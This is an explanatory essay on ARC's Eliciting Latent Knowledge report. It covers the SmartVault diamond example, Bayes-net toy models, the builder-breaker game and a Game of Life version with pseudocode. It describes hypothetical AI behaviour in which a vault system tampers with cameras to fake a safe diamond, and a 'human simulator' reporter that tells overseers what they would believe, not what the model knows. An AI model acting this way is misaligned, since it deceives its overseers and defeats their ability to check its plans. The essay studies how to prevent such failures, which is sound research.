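# Bayes-net predictors and ontology mismatch as test cases for alignment proposals

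## The research game and the diamond vault

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. One open problem arises when a trained model has information that people need but cannot check themselves, for example that a reassuring video feed is fake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named this problem and tried out a series of possible solutions on paper. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, published the report in December 2021. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu wrote it with Ajeya Cotra, an outside collaborator who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

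Most of the report's arguments use one imaginary setting, in which an AI system and a human each reason about the world with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables with arrows between them and a probability rule for each variable. The two sets of variables have no simple correspondence. The AI's variables might describe atoms, while the human's describe diamonds and robbers. A reasoner's ontology is the set of variables or concepts it uses to describe the world, and this kind of difference between two ontologies is called an ontology mismatch. *ARC's first technical report*, the post in which the Alignment Research Center announced the work, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

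### The vault

The running example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. The building has a vast number of sensors and actuators, and the right combination of them can stop even very sophisticated robberies. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so the owner has an AI system operate them.

The system is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch and rate forecast videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure considers many candidate sequences, and the vault executes the one whose forecast video gets the highest rating. This design is appealing because a person who cannot follow what all the actuators are doing can still look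 at the end of the video and see whether the diamond is on its pedestal.

The ratings, however, depend only on what people can see in the forecast. Some sequences of actions keep the thief out, while others let the diamond be stolen but leave a convincing fake in its place, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The footage looks equally good in all these cases, so the ratings are equally high and the search does not favour real defences over fake ones.

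The owner could install more cameras, perhaps cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it. It may stop working once the system's plans become sophisticated enough, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard against the security system itself is in an unstable position. A guard who walks in to check counts as one more sensor, because in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report. The owner could also refuse to use any AI that picks incomprehensible plans by their predicted results, but ARC worries that if such systems turn out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong economic incentive to build them.

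### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC would rather use information inside the predictor to check on the diamond. If the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond after someone hijacks the camera, something in its internal computation must reflect the hijacking, since the contents of the room no longer determine the picture. So ARC adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. When the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the hijacking works.

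The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is to train that reporter to be honest. Christiano and colleagues start from an "unaligned benchmark", which consists of a model architecture, a loss function (the score that training drives down) and an optimisation algorithm that chooses the model's parameters. A solution must supply a modified architecture that can also take questions, and a modified training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The trained model must run about as fast as the benchmark and do the original job about as well. When asked a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. The quotation marks are ARC's; it has no formal definition of knowledge and judges each case informally. The limits on speed and computation matter because people would have a reason to use the unsafe method if the safe one were much slower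 or needed much more computation.

The training data makes this hard because people can label the situations they understand but can't reliably label those in which the camera fools them. A reporter that fits every label might be translating the predictor's variables into human terms, as intended, or it might be computing what a human would believe after watching the video.

### A Bayes net with three variables

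A Bayes net builds a large probability distribution out of small pieces. The standard definition, as in the lecture notes Stanford CS221's *Bayesian networks*, starts with variables X₁ to Xₙ and a set of arrows between them that never form a loop. The variables with arrows into Xᵢ are its parents. Each variable has a local rule, which gives the probability of each of its values once the values of its parents are known. Multiplying the local rules together gives the joint distribution, the probability of every complete state of affairs:

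P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A small Bayes net for the vault needs three variables. *Robbery* is true if a thief takes the diamond. *Tampering* is true if somebody has rigged the camera to show a diamond whatever happens. *Picture* is what the camera shows. Arrows run from robbery and tampering to the picture, and no arrow links robbery to tampering, so those two are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that robbery has a probability of 10% and tampering 5%. The picture is deterministic and shows a diamond unless there is a robbery and no tampering. Multiplying the probabilities then gives the probability of each of the four possible worlds.

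| Robbery | Tampering | Picture | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | diamond | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| no | yes | diamond | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| yes | no | empty pedestal | 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 |
| yes | yes | diamond | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 |

Inference means fixing what one has observed and recomputing the rest. Suppose the picture shows a diamond. That rules out the world with the empty pedestal, and the three remaining worlds have a total probability of 0.905. A robbery happens in only one of them:

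P(robbery | picture shows diamond) = 0.005 / 0.905 ≈ 0.0055

The footage has cut the probability of a robbery from 10% to about half a per cent. If the owner then learns that somebody tampered with the camera, only two possible worlds remain, one without a robbery (probability 0.045) and one with a robbery (probability 0.005). The probability of a robbery is then 0.005 / 0.050, or 10% again, so the footage no longer provides any evidence about whether a robbery happened.

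This pattern is called explaining away. Stanford CS221 illustrates it with an alarm that goes off if there is a burglary or an earthquake, each with a probability of, say, 5%. Hearing the alarm raises the probability of a burglary to about 51%, and learning that there was an earthquake lowers it back to 5%. In the vault, a diamond can appear in the picture either because there was no robbery or because there was tampering.

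The miniature also shows how the search goes wrong. With the numbers above, the camera shows a diamond 90.5% of the time. A plan that strengthens the locks and cuts the chance of a robbery to 2% raises this to 98.1%. A plan that ignores the locks and increases the chance of tampering to 90% raises it to 99%, though the thief still takes the diamond 10% of the time. A search that picks plans by how often the camera shows a diamond therefore chooses the tampering plan. The value of the tampering variable in the net distinguishes the two plans, and the owner wants the reporter to pass on that value.

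Larger nets work the same way but take much more computation to use. Generating a random world is easy, by starting with the variables that have no parents and following the arrows, but working back from an observation to its causes is computationally intractable in general. ARC asks readers to imagine a predictor that lists every possible world, as the table does, while granting that a real one would have to approximate.

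### A round of the game

Christiano and colleagues test proposals in a game between a builder, who proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker, who describes how it could fail. A round has five steps, shown here with the opening round in ARC's report.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. The opening one is to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence, using scenarios in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and to hope that honest answers carry over to harder scenarios.
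2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical way the world, the predictor and the human could be. In the opening round, the predictor and the human make their predictions with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that test case, namely one that translates from the predictor's net into the human's.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, namely one that takes the predicted video and does inference in the human's net.
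5. The builder can contest the story by asking for more detail, pointing out contradictions, or arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins that argument, the breaker has to propose a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, though in practice the builder often gets to revise the desired reporter first. The breaker wins the first round because, even if the human labellers never make a mistake, the good reporter and the bad one give the same answers on all the training data and so have the same loss. We don't know which of them training would find, and for ARC that is enough to reject the strategy.

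The players rarely spell everything out. A builder usually starts with a broad idea that could cover many training strategies, and the breaker looks for a counterexample that defeats all of them. The builder fills in details only if the breaker struggles, and those details give the breaker something more definite to attack. ARC compares this to a mathematician's informal proof, which is fine as long as the mathematician could formalise it if asked. A vague counterexample that nobody can make precise is a warning sign that the players are relying on intuitions they can't back up.

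ARC hopes the game will end with either a strategy that holds up on paper and is ready for experiments, or a test case in which every strategy anyone can think of fails. The second outcome would cast doubt on the intuition that the problem should be solvable.

### Why the worst case

Under these rules, one coherent failure story is enough to reject a proposal, however improbable the story is. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard mainly because they fear running out of time. A method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, especially if it relies on those systems being unable to outsmart people. There might be little warning, and fast progress in AI would leave even less time to find a replacement. The researchers therefore want strategies that work however far developers scale up their models and whatever those models learn. A strategy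 that is safe only because today's networks happen to represent the world in a convenient way might not be safe for the next generation.

ARC also thinks the worst case may be easier to study. To find out how a strategy typically behaves, researchers have to train networks, measure them, and consider whether the results will hold for other networks. To show that a strategy *can* fail, they need only one story of how it fails, which they can look for in a setting as simple as two Bayes nets. ARC says it can "test" many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. Working on paper also let it examine failures that were hard to produce in experiments in 2021 because the models were too weak.

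Many machine-learning researchers told ARC that they distrust this sort of theory because it lacks good feedback and has only a tenuous connection to real risks. ARC shares many of those concerns, but replies that the game provides its own feedback, because players work only with strategies and counterexamples they believe they can make precise, and count it as a failure when they can't.

That seems a fair answer to the worry about rigour, but it leaves open how often real networks resemble the test case. A strategy that loses the game might still work on every network anyone trains. Christiano and colleagues evidently agree, because their advice for dealing with a powerful AI at short notice includes several ideas that the breaker had already beaten. They would train many reporters with different data and different regularisers (penalties that favour one kind of model over others that fit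 the data equally well), and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter flags tampering.

They were also unsure whether the game can be won. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The report notes that its authors differed on such estimates.

### Where the method came from

Christiano and colleagues say that Christiano's earlier post, *My research methodology*, describes essentially the same method, which their report restricts to algorithms that try to learn a reporter. They also relate the method to *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, a 2015 Arbital piece in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued for predicting failures ahead of time. Yudkowsky is concerned about AI systems that behave well until they reach some threshold of ability and then behave worse. Some of these systems form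 no bad intention beforehand, so even a perfect view of their earlier thoughts would not reveal the problem. People therefore have to predict these failures rather than wait to observe them.

ARC lists three ways it differs from Yudkowsky. It cares more about the day-to-day work of research than about the underlying philosophy. It is more open to "weird" counterexamples, which seem plausible but unlikely. It also does not claim that its method is necessary for aligning powerful AI.

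Another difference is that the second step of ARC's game requires the breaker to supply an explicit model of the difficulty. According to a remark at the foot of the Arbital page, many of the predicted difficulties had no such model behind them. For instance, nobody had clearly described a level of capability at which a poor understanding of self-referential reasoning would lead to catastrophe. Such a description would help to show that the problem was critical and to establish exactly what it was. In the model that ARC's report uses most, the predictor and the human each have a Bayes net.

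## The toy setting: two Bayes nets and two reporters

People can inspect three nodes in the predictor's Bayes net: the first part of the video, the sequence of actions, and the second part of the video, which shows what happened after the actions. The rest are latent variables, which the predictor has to infer. ARC puts no limit on what these describe, so one might represent whether the diamond is in the room and another the voltage on a particular wire.

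To forecast the result of a plan, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions. It then works out the joint distribution of everything else and outputs the part that concerns the later footage. Write b for the first part of the video (before), a for the actions, v for the later video and z for the latent variables. If z contains everything that affects the later footage, the forecast is

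P_AI(v | b, a) = Σ_z P_AI(v | z) × P_AI(z | b, a)

where the sum runs over every possible setting of the latent variables. The forecast adds together settings in which the vault held off the thief and settings in which somebody rigged the camera, but a reporter that can read z can still tell them apart.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe one practical way to approximate this, a variational autoencoder. This is a kind of neural network that learns to summarise each observation as a list of numbers and to reconstruct the observation from the list. Here z is the list. The network learns what z to expect given b and a, what z to infer once it has also seen v, and what footage to expect given z. Training minimises

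loss = KL( P(z | b, a, v) ‖ P(z | b, a) ) − log P(v | z)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's distribution over z given the footage is from its distribution without it. The second is large when the footage is unlikely given z. In the standard form of this loss, z in the second term is drawn from the distribution that takes v into account. ARC's pseudocode draws it from the one that doesn't, which looks like a slip and doesn't affect the argument.

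### The human's net

ARC assumes that the people who label the training data also use a Bayes net, with their own variables h. A labeller watches both parts of the video, sees the list of actions, infers P_H(h | b, a, v), and uses the relevant variables to answer each question. For simplicity, ARC also assumes that all labellers share one net.

The labeller has the same footage and list of actions as the predictor had in training, but the predictor has a better model of what produces the footage. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in which a drone streams data from its camera and laser range-finder to an AI and a human operator. The operator can't interpret the laser data, so the AI makes much better guesses about the shapes and distances of nearby objects, even though both have to infer these. Friedl and colleagues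 point out that ARC never specifies whose latent variables "latent knowledge" refers to. They take it to mean knowledge about variables that the person asking the question can't observe, whether or not the AI can.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

The reporter links the two nets. It receives z and a question, and must fill in values for the human's variables before it can answer. ARC considers two ways of doing this.

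Direct translator: h = f(z)

Human simulator: h drawn from P_H(h | b, a, v), where v is the footage that the predictor forecasts

The direct translator applies a function f that turns settings of the predictor's variables into settings of the human's. Suppose the human's net has a variable for the location of the diamond, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a variable for every point in space, which records what is there. To translate, f finds the diamond among these points and returns whichever of the three values describes its location. f does not use the footage, so a fake diamond on screen does not change the answer.

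The human simulator uses only the predictor's forecast of the footage and reports what a labeller would conclude from it. If the human's net were the three-variable net with robbery, tampering and picture, the simulator would put the probability of a robbery at about 0.55% whenever the forecast showed a diamond, even if the predictor's own variables recorded a thief leaving with the diamond.

Christiano had written down both reporters in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. There the human has a set S of possible histories of the world, the AI has a different set S′, and both can work out what the cameras would show in each of their own histories. The intended reporter uses a map c from S′ to S, which does the same job as f. The bad reporter uses an indirect map c*. It takes one of the AI's histories, works out what the cameras would show, and infers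 which of the human's histories could have produced that footage:

c*(s′) = P( s | footage from s = footage from s′ )

Suppose S′ contains two histories, one with a real cat in the room and one in which a hacked camera shows a cat. The map c sends the first to "real cat" and the second to "hacked camera", whereas c* sends both to "real cat".

Christiano also noticed that c* can translate nearly identical histories very differently. If the hacker leaves a visible glitch in the video, c* translates the history as "hacked camera". Without the glitch, c* translates it as "real cat", though almost nothing about the room has changed. He hoped to train for c by requiring similar histories to have similar translations, but could not make this work, because it is hard to learn what counts as a small change inside the AI's model without using c* to define it.

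The human simulator needs a copy of the human's net. It might reuse one from the predictor, which may have to model people anyway to forecast footage of them. Christiano first had this case in mind. ARC's report assumes instead that the reporter learns the human's net by itself. This requires fewer assumptions and applies to predictors in any domain. It is also the harder case, because a training method that stopped the reporter from reusing the predictor's copy would not stop it from learning its own.

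The simulator also needs a source of randomness to sample from P_H. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for solutions to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and one idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more as the predictor's state, z, changes. The hope was that a simulator's answers would vary less because it looks only at the footage. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator uses z as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. Its answers then vary with z but contain no more information about the vault than before.

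### Why training cannot separate them

In some training examples, the labeller can tell what happened. For example, a thief might hold a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera with the edge of the photograph visible. The labeller is nearly certain of tampering, so P_H puts nearly all its probability on tampering, and the simulator reports it. The predictor's variables also record the photograph, so f(z) reports tampering too. ARC's loss for the reporter is zero for a good answer and positive for a bad one, so both reporters get zero loss.

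The same is true of every other example that a labeller can judge correctly. The two reporters differ when P_H puts most of its probability on something false, and the training data contains no such cases. Christiano had described this danger, without using Bayes nets, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*.

Friedl and colleagues have since turned this argument into a theorem. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and the score it receives. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report that lists temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects all three measurements, but nobody records it. Developers can therefore reward correct answers about rainfall, but they can score answers about sunshine only by what they infer from the report, so the diagram has no arrow from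 sunshine to the score.

The theorem concerns "robustly capable" agents, which choose the available policy with the highest training score however the probabilities in their environment change. If a training strategy does not favour some of these agents over others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluators instead of an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct. A strategy that depends only on feedback about behaviour therefore cannot guarantee honesty.

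This result is about guarantees, not how often training would produce the simulator. Friedl and colleagues also show that, in some circumstances, correct feedback gives an agent an incentive to answer honestly. The result doesn't cover strategies that examine how a reporter computes its answers, which ARC pursued next. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded informally that they needed information beyond behaviour, because many reporters would get a good loss and some would behave badly outside the training data.

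### Labelling errors favour the simulator

The two reporters get equal loss only if the labels are perfect. Suppose a labeller watches a clever theft, sees nothing wrong and confidently writes "the diamond is safe". The simulator gives the same wrong answer and gets zero loss, while the direct translator reports the theft and is penalized for contradicting the label. In *A problem and three ideas*, Christiano called the direct translator the "intended" policy and the simulator the "instrumental" policy, and noted that the instrumental policy does better wherever the labels are wrong.

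Systematic errors, which follow from what the labeller saw and believed, always favour the simulator over the translator. A typing error hurts both reporters equally, since neither can predict it from the footage. With a billion examples, even a systematic error rate of one in a billion would leave about one example on which the simulator does better.

ARC has several ideas for reducing the problem. Developers could penalise an answer only when a human judges it unambiguously worse than an alternative, so that harmless differences in wording or confidence don't count against the translator. They could train an AI critic to point out ways a labeller might be wrong, and leave out cases where the labeller becomes unsure. They could also look for the few examples that most influence how the reporter behaves in confusing situations, then check these more carefully or discard them. Training could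 tolerate a much higher error rate if the reporter learned from only 10,000 examples, provided that it didn't learn quickly by sharing the predictor's parameters, which might make the simulator more likely.

Christiano and colleagues set labelling errors aside for most of their report because they think the simulator is a threat even with perfect labels. In their view, a training method that favoured the translator when the labels were perfect would probably still do so with a small number of errors, and until someone finds such a method, nobody can tell how many errors would be too many. Some writers treat labelling errors as the main obstacle, and Christiano and colleagues read Yudkowsky this way.

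### A worked example

ARC also describes a case in which the two reporters give visibly different patterns of answers. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Across a range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore appears safe about 2% of the time. (ARC grants that 1% would be far too high a chance of tampering for random actions.)

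Some of the plans have an innocuous-looking feature, X. For instance, they might repeatedly access one location in memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and is a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor models this effect and assigns tampering a 49% probability given X. The human can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but doesn't see why it matters and leaves the probability at 1%. Both assign a successful defence a 1% probability.

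We assume tampering and a successful defence are independent in each net. The table shows the probability of each outcome given X. The direct translator's figures match the predictor's because it translates each of the predictor's possible worlds correctly.

| What happens | Human's net | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering only | 0.99% | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| Successful defence only | 0.99% | 0.51% | 24.63% |
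| Both | 0.01% | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Neither | 98.01% | 50.49% | 50.49% |

The simulator's column takes two steps. It starts with the predictor's forecast, in which the diamond visibly disappears 50.49% of the time and looks safe the other 49.51%. When the diamond visibly disappears, the human's net implies that there was neither tampering nor a successful defence. When it looks safe, the simulator has to explain the footage with the human's net, where the three ways for this to happen have a total probability of 1.99%:

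P_H(tampering only | X, looks safe) = 0.99 / 1.99 ≈ 49.75%

P_H(defence only | X, looks safe) = 0.99 / 1.99 ≈ 49.75%

P_H(both | X, looks safe) = 0.01 / 1.99 ≈ 0.50%

Multiplying each of these by 49.51%, the chance that the diamond looks safe in the first place, gives the figures in the table.

Christiano and colleagues give the simulator's probability of both as 0.5%, which is twice the correct value. They seem to have left out the last multiplication. They include it for tampering in a footnote, where 50% × 50% = 25%, and the same step reduces 0.5% to about 0.25%. Their figure of 0.5% for the direct translator is correct, since 49% × 1% = 0.49%. Correcting the error slightly strengthens the conclusion they draw from the example.

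The simulator's answers are suspiciously correlated. Overall, it reports tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defence about 25% of the time. If the two reports were independent, it would give both about 6% of the time, but it does so only 0.25% of the time. The correlation coefficient is about −0.32, compared with zero for the direct translator.

Explaining away, in which tampering and a successful defence compete to account for the footage, is only part of the reason. It also happens with ordinary plans, for which the human's probabilities are accurate, but there the simulator's answers come out independent when taken over all the footage. With X, the diamond looks safe far more often than the human expects:

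r = P_AI(looks safe | X) / P_H(looks safe | X) = 49.51 / 1.99 ≈ 24.9

The simulator multiplies by r the human's probability for every world in which the diamond looks safe. The probabilities of tampering and of a successful defence each rise from 1% to 24.9%, and the probability of both together rises from 0.01% to 0.249%. For the two to stay independent, the probability of both would have to rise by a factor of r². The correlation is therefore negative when r is greater than 1, zero when r is 1, and positive when r is less than 1, which happens when the human expects the diamond to look safe more often than it does.

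An owner who relied on the simulator would also draw the wrong conclusion about X. The real chance of a successful defence is 1% with or without X, but the simulator's answers put it at 25% with X, so plans that access the memory location would seem much better at protecting the diamond. In cases where the footage shows a diamond, the simulator would put the chance of tampering at about 50%, when the true figure is 99%.

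The two causes might not be independent, as ARC acknowledges, because the vault might have the resources to do only one of them. If the predictor treats them as mutually exclusive, the direct translator's answers will also be negatively correlated. With ARC's probabilities this correlation is about −0.10, so the simulator's is still clearly more negative. But this does not hold in every case where the human underestimates how often the diamond looks safe, as ARC claims it does. If the predictor gave tampering and a successful defence 25% each and treated them as exclusive, while the human still thought them independent at 1% each, the coefficients would be −0.33 for the translator and −0.32 for the simulator. ARC bases a proposed training penalty on the negative correlation, which is good evidence of a simulator only if one has some idea of how the real causes are related.

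### Does a correct translation exist?

All of this assumes that a correct function f exists. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot precisely specify what f should do, or even why one should expect it to exist. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks readers to imagine that the two nets can be mapped onto each other, but says it does not know how to do this.

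ARC expects a translation to exist because both nets predict the same world well. Presumably, each net predicts well because its variables correspond in some way to reality. One could then translate from the predictor's variables to reality, and from reality to the human's variables, and f would combine the two steps. This is an intuition about why the nets work, and ARC offers no procedure for finding either correspondence.

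It is easy to find a function from z to h. A human simulator that uses z as a random seed is one, and it even gets the footage right. ARC can't say in general what distinguishes the correct translation from a fabrication that happens to fit.

Christiano and colleagues think they can postpone this question, because the breaker needs only one counterexample and can choose a case where everyone agrees what the translator should say. For example, if a thief has taken the diamond and the predictor's variables record the theft, a reporter that says the diamond is safe is clearly wrong, even without a theory of translation. ARC also has an example set in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, where it can write f out in full. If some strategy passed all the clear cases, the breaker could move on to cases where the right answer was in doubt.

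That is a good defence of using the toy setting to reject proposals. It is a weaker reason to trust a proposal that survives, since a real reporter might also have to translate concepts for which nobody has worked out what f should be.

ARC discusses some borderline concepts by asking what the human's concept explains. For example, a predictor might describe the world as constantly changing fields and have no variable for a chair. If someone asks whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago, ARC thinks the reporter should say yes, because in the human's model "the same chair" explains why the chair looks the same as before. If somebody had swapped the chair for a replica, it would look the same for a different reason, and the reporter should not say that it had stayed where it was.

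A harder case is a human who believes that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI believes in viruses. When ten guests fall ill after a party, ARC would want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because there is something real behind the pattern the human explains as miasma. It would not want that answer if someone had poisoned each guest. But the human's idea of miasma is too vague to settle most questions about it, and ARC would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a convincing failure.

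Even a correct translation leaves things out. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano imagines an AI that models bacteria, while the human has only the concept of being sick. The map c discards where each kind of bacteria lives, and the human sees illness as partly random. He then considers a plan involving tiny machines that can overpower people. If the human has no concept of them, an honest translation of the plan might look harmless.

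Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives his reasons for thinking it probably is not. Events that people can't understand matter to them only through consequences they can understand. Suppose the machines made small changes to people's brains that left them wanting to make more paperclips. Each change might look like random noise to a human, but an AI that knew the changes all pushed in the same direction could report that fact without explaining the machines. Christiano called this view tentative and was not certain the argument worked. The argument also needs a reporter that uses c. A reporter that used c* could miss even the consequences that people understand, because the machines might have hacked the cameras.

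## A fully specified version in the Game of Life

The vault example doesn't specify either set of variables, but in an appendix Christiano and colleagues work out their Game of Life example in enough detail to write both reporters as code.

The world is an endless flat grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. Time moves in steps. At each step every cell updates at once, according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive:

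- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

These rules produce objects that aren't defined in the rules. The best known is the glider, a group of five live cells that cycles through four shapes. It returns to its original shape every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

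### What the predictor and the humans know

The predictor has learned the rules. Its latent state is a probability distribution over cell histories, each of which records the state of every cell at every step. It updates this distribution on the sensor readings so far and uses it to predict later ones.

The humans' sensors show only the total number of live cells in each 1000 × 1000 square, and the humans explain these totals with a short list of objects. For example, they infer a glider when an excess of five live cells moves across the grid. The table gives ARC's list, with the usual names of the patterns that fit each description.

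| Type | Likely pattern | Live cells | Behaviour | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | none | varies | grows and shrinks randomly | collisions between objects |
| Stable | none | varies | still | Active, on 10% of steps |
| A | block | 4 | still | Active, on 5% of steps |
| B | blinker | 3 | moves back and forth | Active, on 3% of steps |
| C | beacon | 6–8 | flickers | Active, on 1% of steps |
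| D | glider | 5 | moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active, on 2% of steps |
| E | heavyweight spaceship | 13 | moves orthogonally at speed 2 | Active, on 0.1% of steps |

Active and Stable are catch-all categories for readings that confuse the humans. Speed 1 evidently means one cell every four steps, because in one of ARC's sample answers a D moves from (4, 10) at step 30 to (5, 11) at step 34. That answer is more precise than the sensors, since a total for a million cells doesn't show where in the square a glider is. A question about a whole square fits the set-up better.

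### The two reporters in pseudocode

Each observer has an inference procedure, and each reporter uses one or both of them.

```
predictor_inference(readings so far):
    start from the predictor's prior over cell histories
    discard histories that contradict the readings so far
    rescale the rest to sum to 1

human_inference(readings):
    start from the human's prior over object histories
    discard histories that contradict the readings
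    rescale the rest to sum to 1

direct_translator(object, place, time):
    pattern = the cell pattern for this object
    answer = 0
    for each cell history c in the predictor's distribution:
        if c contains pattern at this place and time:
            answer = answer + P_AI(c)
    return answer

human_simulator(object, place, time):
    answer = 0
    for each cell history c in the predictor's distribution:
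        readings = what the sensors show in c
        for each object history h in human_inference(readings):
            if h contains object at this place and time:
                answer = answer + P_AI(c) × P_H(h)
    return answer
```

The one important difference from ARC's code is that ARC's human_inference starts from the predictor's prior, which must be a mistake. ARC defines a separate prior for the human but never uses it, and its later analysis treats the rules for objects as the main part of human inference. With the predictor's prior, the procedure would operate on cells, which the humans know nothing about.

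The pattern lookup is also incomplete. ARC can write out the correct translation for the five named objects, although the translator needs to check several patterns for a glider, which has four shapes and can travel in four directions. Active and Stable have no fixed pattern, so ARC would need another rule to decide which arrangements of cells count as Active.

### Is there a glider here at time t?

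Suppose the predictor's distribution contains three cell histories. In the first, which has probability 60%, a glider is in the square at time t. In the second, which has probability 30%, there is no glider, but an elaborate machine changes the cell totals just as a passing glider would. In the third, which has probability 10%, the square is empty and the totals don't change. A human who saw the totals change this way would be 99% sure there was a glider, and one who saw them stay the same would be sure there was none.

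Direct translator: 0.60 + 0 + 0 = 60%

Human simulator: 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0 = 89.1%

The simulator counts the second history as well as the first, because the two produce the same readings.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier draft by Mark Xu, has a more dramatic version. In it, humans divide the world into gliders, "still life", which doesn't change, and "soup", which changes unpredictably. They want to send a glider safely through a region, so they protect its path with thick walls of still life. Something like nanotechnology then turns part of a wall into soup that keeps its own cell totals steady. The sensor readings still match an intact wall, so a reporter that relies on them labels it still life, even though the glider may already be off course.

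Xu's draft also shows that a correct translation can be hard to train for even when people know what it is. One could require that translating the grid and then applying the human's rules give the same result as running the real grid and then translating it. But a translation that maps everything to an empty grid passes this test, because an empty grid stays empty. A subtler incorrect translation would describe the whole world as a computer, inside the human's model, that calculates the translation at the next step.

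### Why larger objects favour the simulator

Christiano and colleagues use the example to compare the two reporters' length and running time. The translator needs a list of the cells in each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells, n. The simulator needs the human's rules for how objects behave, and ARC assumes that those rules grow more slowly than n.

The argument about time is similar. To find an object, the translator has to check every cell in its pattern, which takes time proportional to n. The simulator has to check whether the sensor readings fit each object history. ARC assumes that humans who think in terms of larger objects also have coarser sensors, so the time this check takes grows more slowly than n.

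Suppose, for example, that the translator needs n lines of code for an object of n cells, and the simulator needs 20√n lines for the human's rules about it. For an object of 25 cells, the translator needs 25 lines and the simulator 100. At 400 cells, both need 400 lines. At 10,000 cells, the translator needs 10,000 lines and the simulator only 2,000. Past some size, the honest reporter is both longer and slower, so a training penalty on either length or time would favour the simulator.

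ARC says only that the translator *could* be longer and slower if the objects were large enough, and the objects in its table are far too small. The five named patterns have at most 33 live cells in total. A list of those cells, even with every shape and direction included, is probably no longer than the humans' rules for how the objects move, form and collide.

The comparison of running times also omits the number of checks the simulator makes. In the pseudocode, the simulator repeats human inference for every cell history, and each time it may have to check a huge number of object histories. ARC considers only how the time per check grows. If the number of checks does not depend on n, a large enough object would still make the translator slower, but the object might have to be enormous.

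### Do large objects need long descriptions?

Hobbyists have built very large objects in the Game of Life that provide a test of ARC's assumptions. *Building the Waterbear spaceship*, by the builder of one of these objects, describes the Caterpillar, a spaceship (any pattern that travels, including the glider) with over 11 million live cells that moves 17 cells every 45 steps. A human could describe its motion in a sentence, which supports the assumption that rules for objects can stay short.

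But the short rule may not be enough to predict the readings. The wiki page *Unidimensional spaceship* describes a pattern that a hobbyist with the username Hippo.69 completed in December 2025. In one phase it is a single line of about 3.7 billion cells, 30.6 million of them alive. It takes about 133 billion steps to move two cells. In between, it burns along its length like a fuse and builds a machine that reads the line as instructions for rebuilding the spaceship. With ARC's sensors, a human would see changing totals in millions of squares, and a rule that gave only the speed would predict few of them. The length argument therefore needs coarser sensors too, although ARC mentions them only when discussing time.

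The assumption that the translator's length must grow in proportion to n is weaker. The Waterbear's builder distinguishes "elementary" patterns such as the glider, in which almost every cell depends on all the others, from "engineered" ones, which people assemble from elementary parts. Engineered patterns can contain long streams of identical parts at regular intervals. A translator could store one part and an instruction to repeat it, which would take much less space than a list of millions of cells. The number of cells is evidently a poor guide to how much information such a pattern requires, since by March 2026 Hippo.69 had built a fifth version of the one-line spaceship with about 4 million live cells, while the first had nearly eight times as many.

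Simple parts do not guarantee a short description, though. According to *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders*, 15 gliders are enough to build any pattern that gliders can build. There are infinitely many such patterns, so the recipes must differ in the distances between the gliders, and those distances can be arbitrarily large. A translator that stored the recipe would need to store these distances as long numbers.

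Some short descriptions also take a lot of computation to use. "A pattern that moves two cells every seven steps" fits on one line, but Eppstein had to search a space of 2¹²⁶ states to find a new one (*Searching for Spaceships*, 2000). A translator that stored the one-line description and searched for the pattern would be short but extremely slow.

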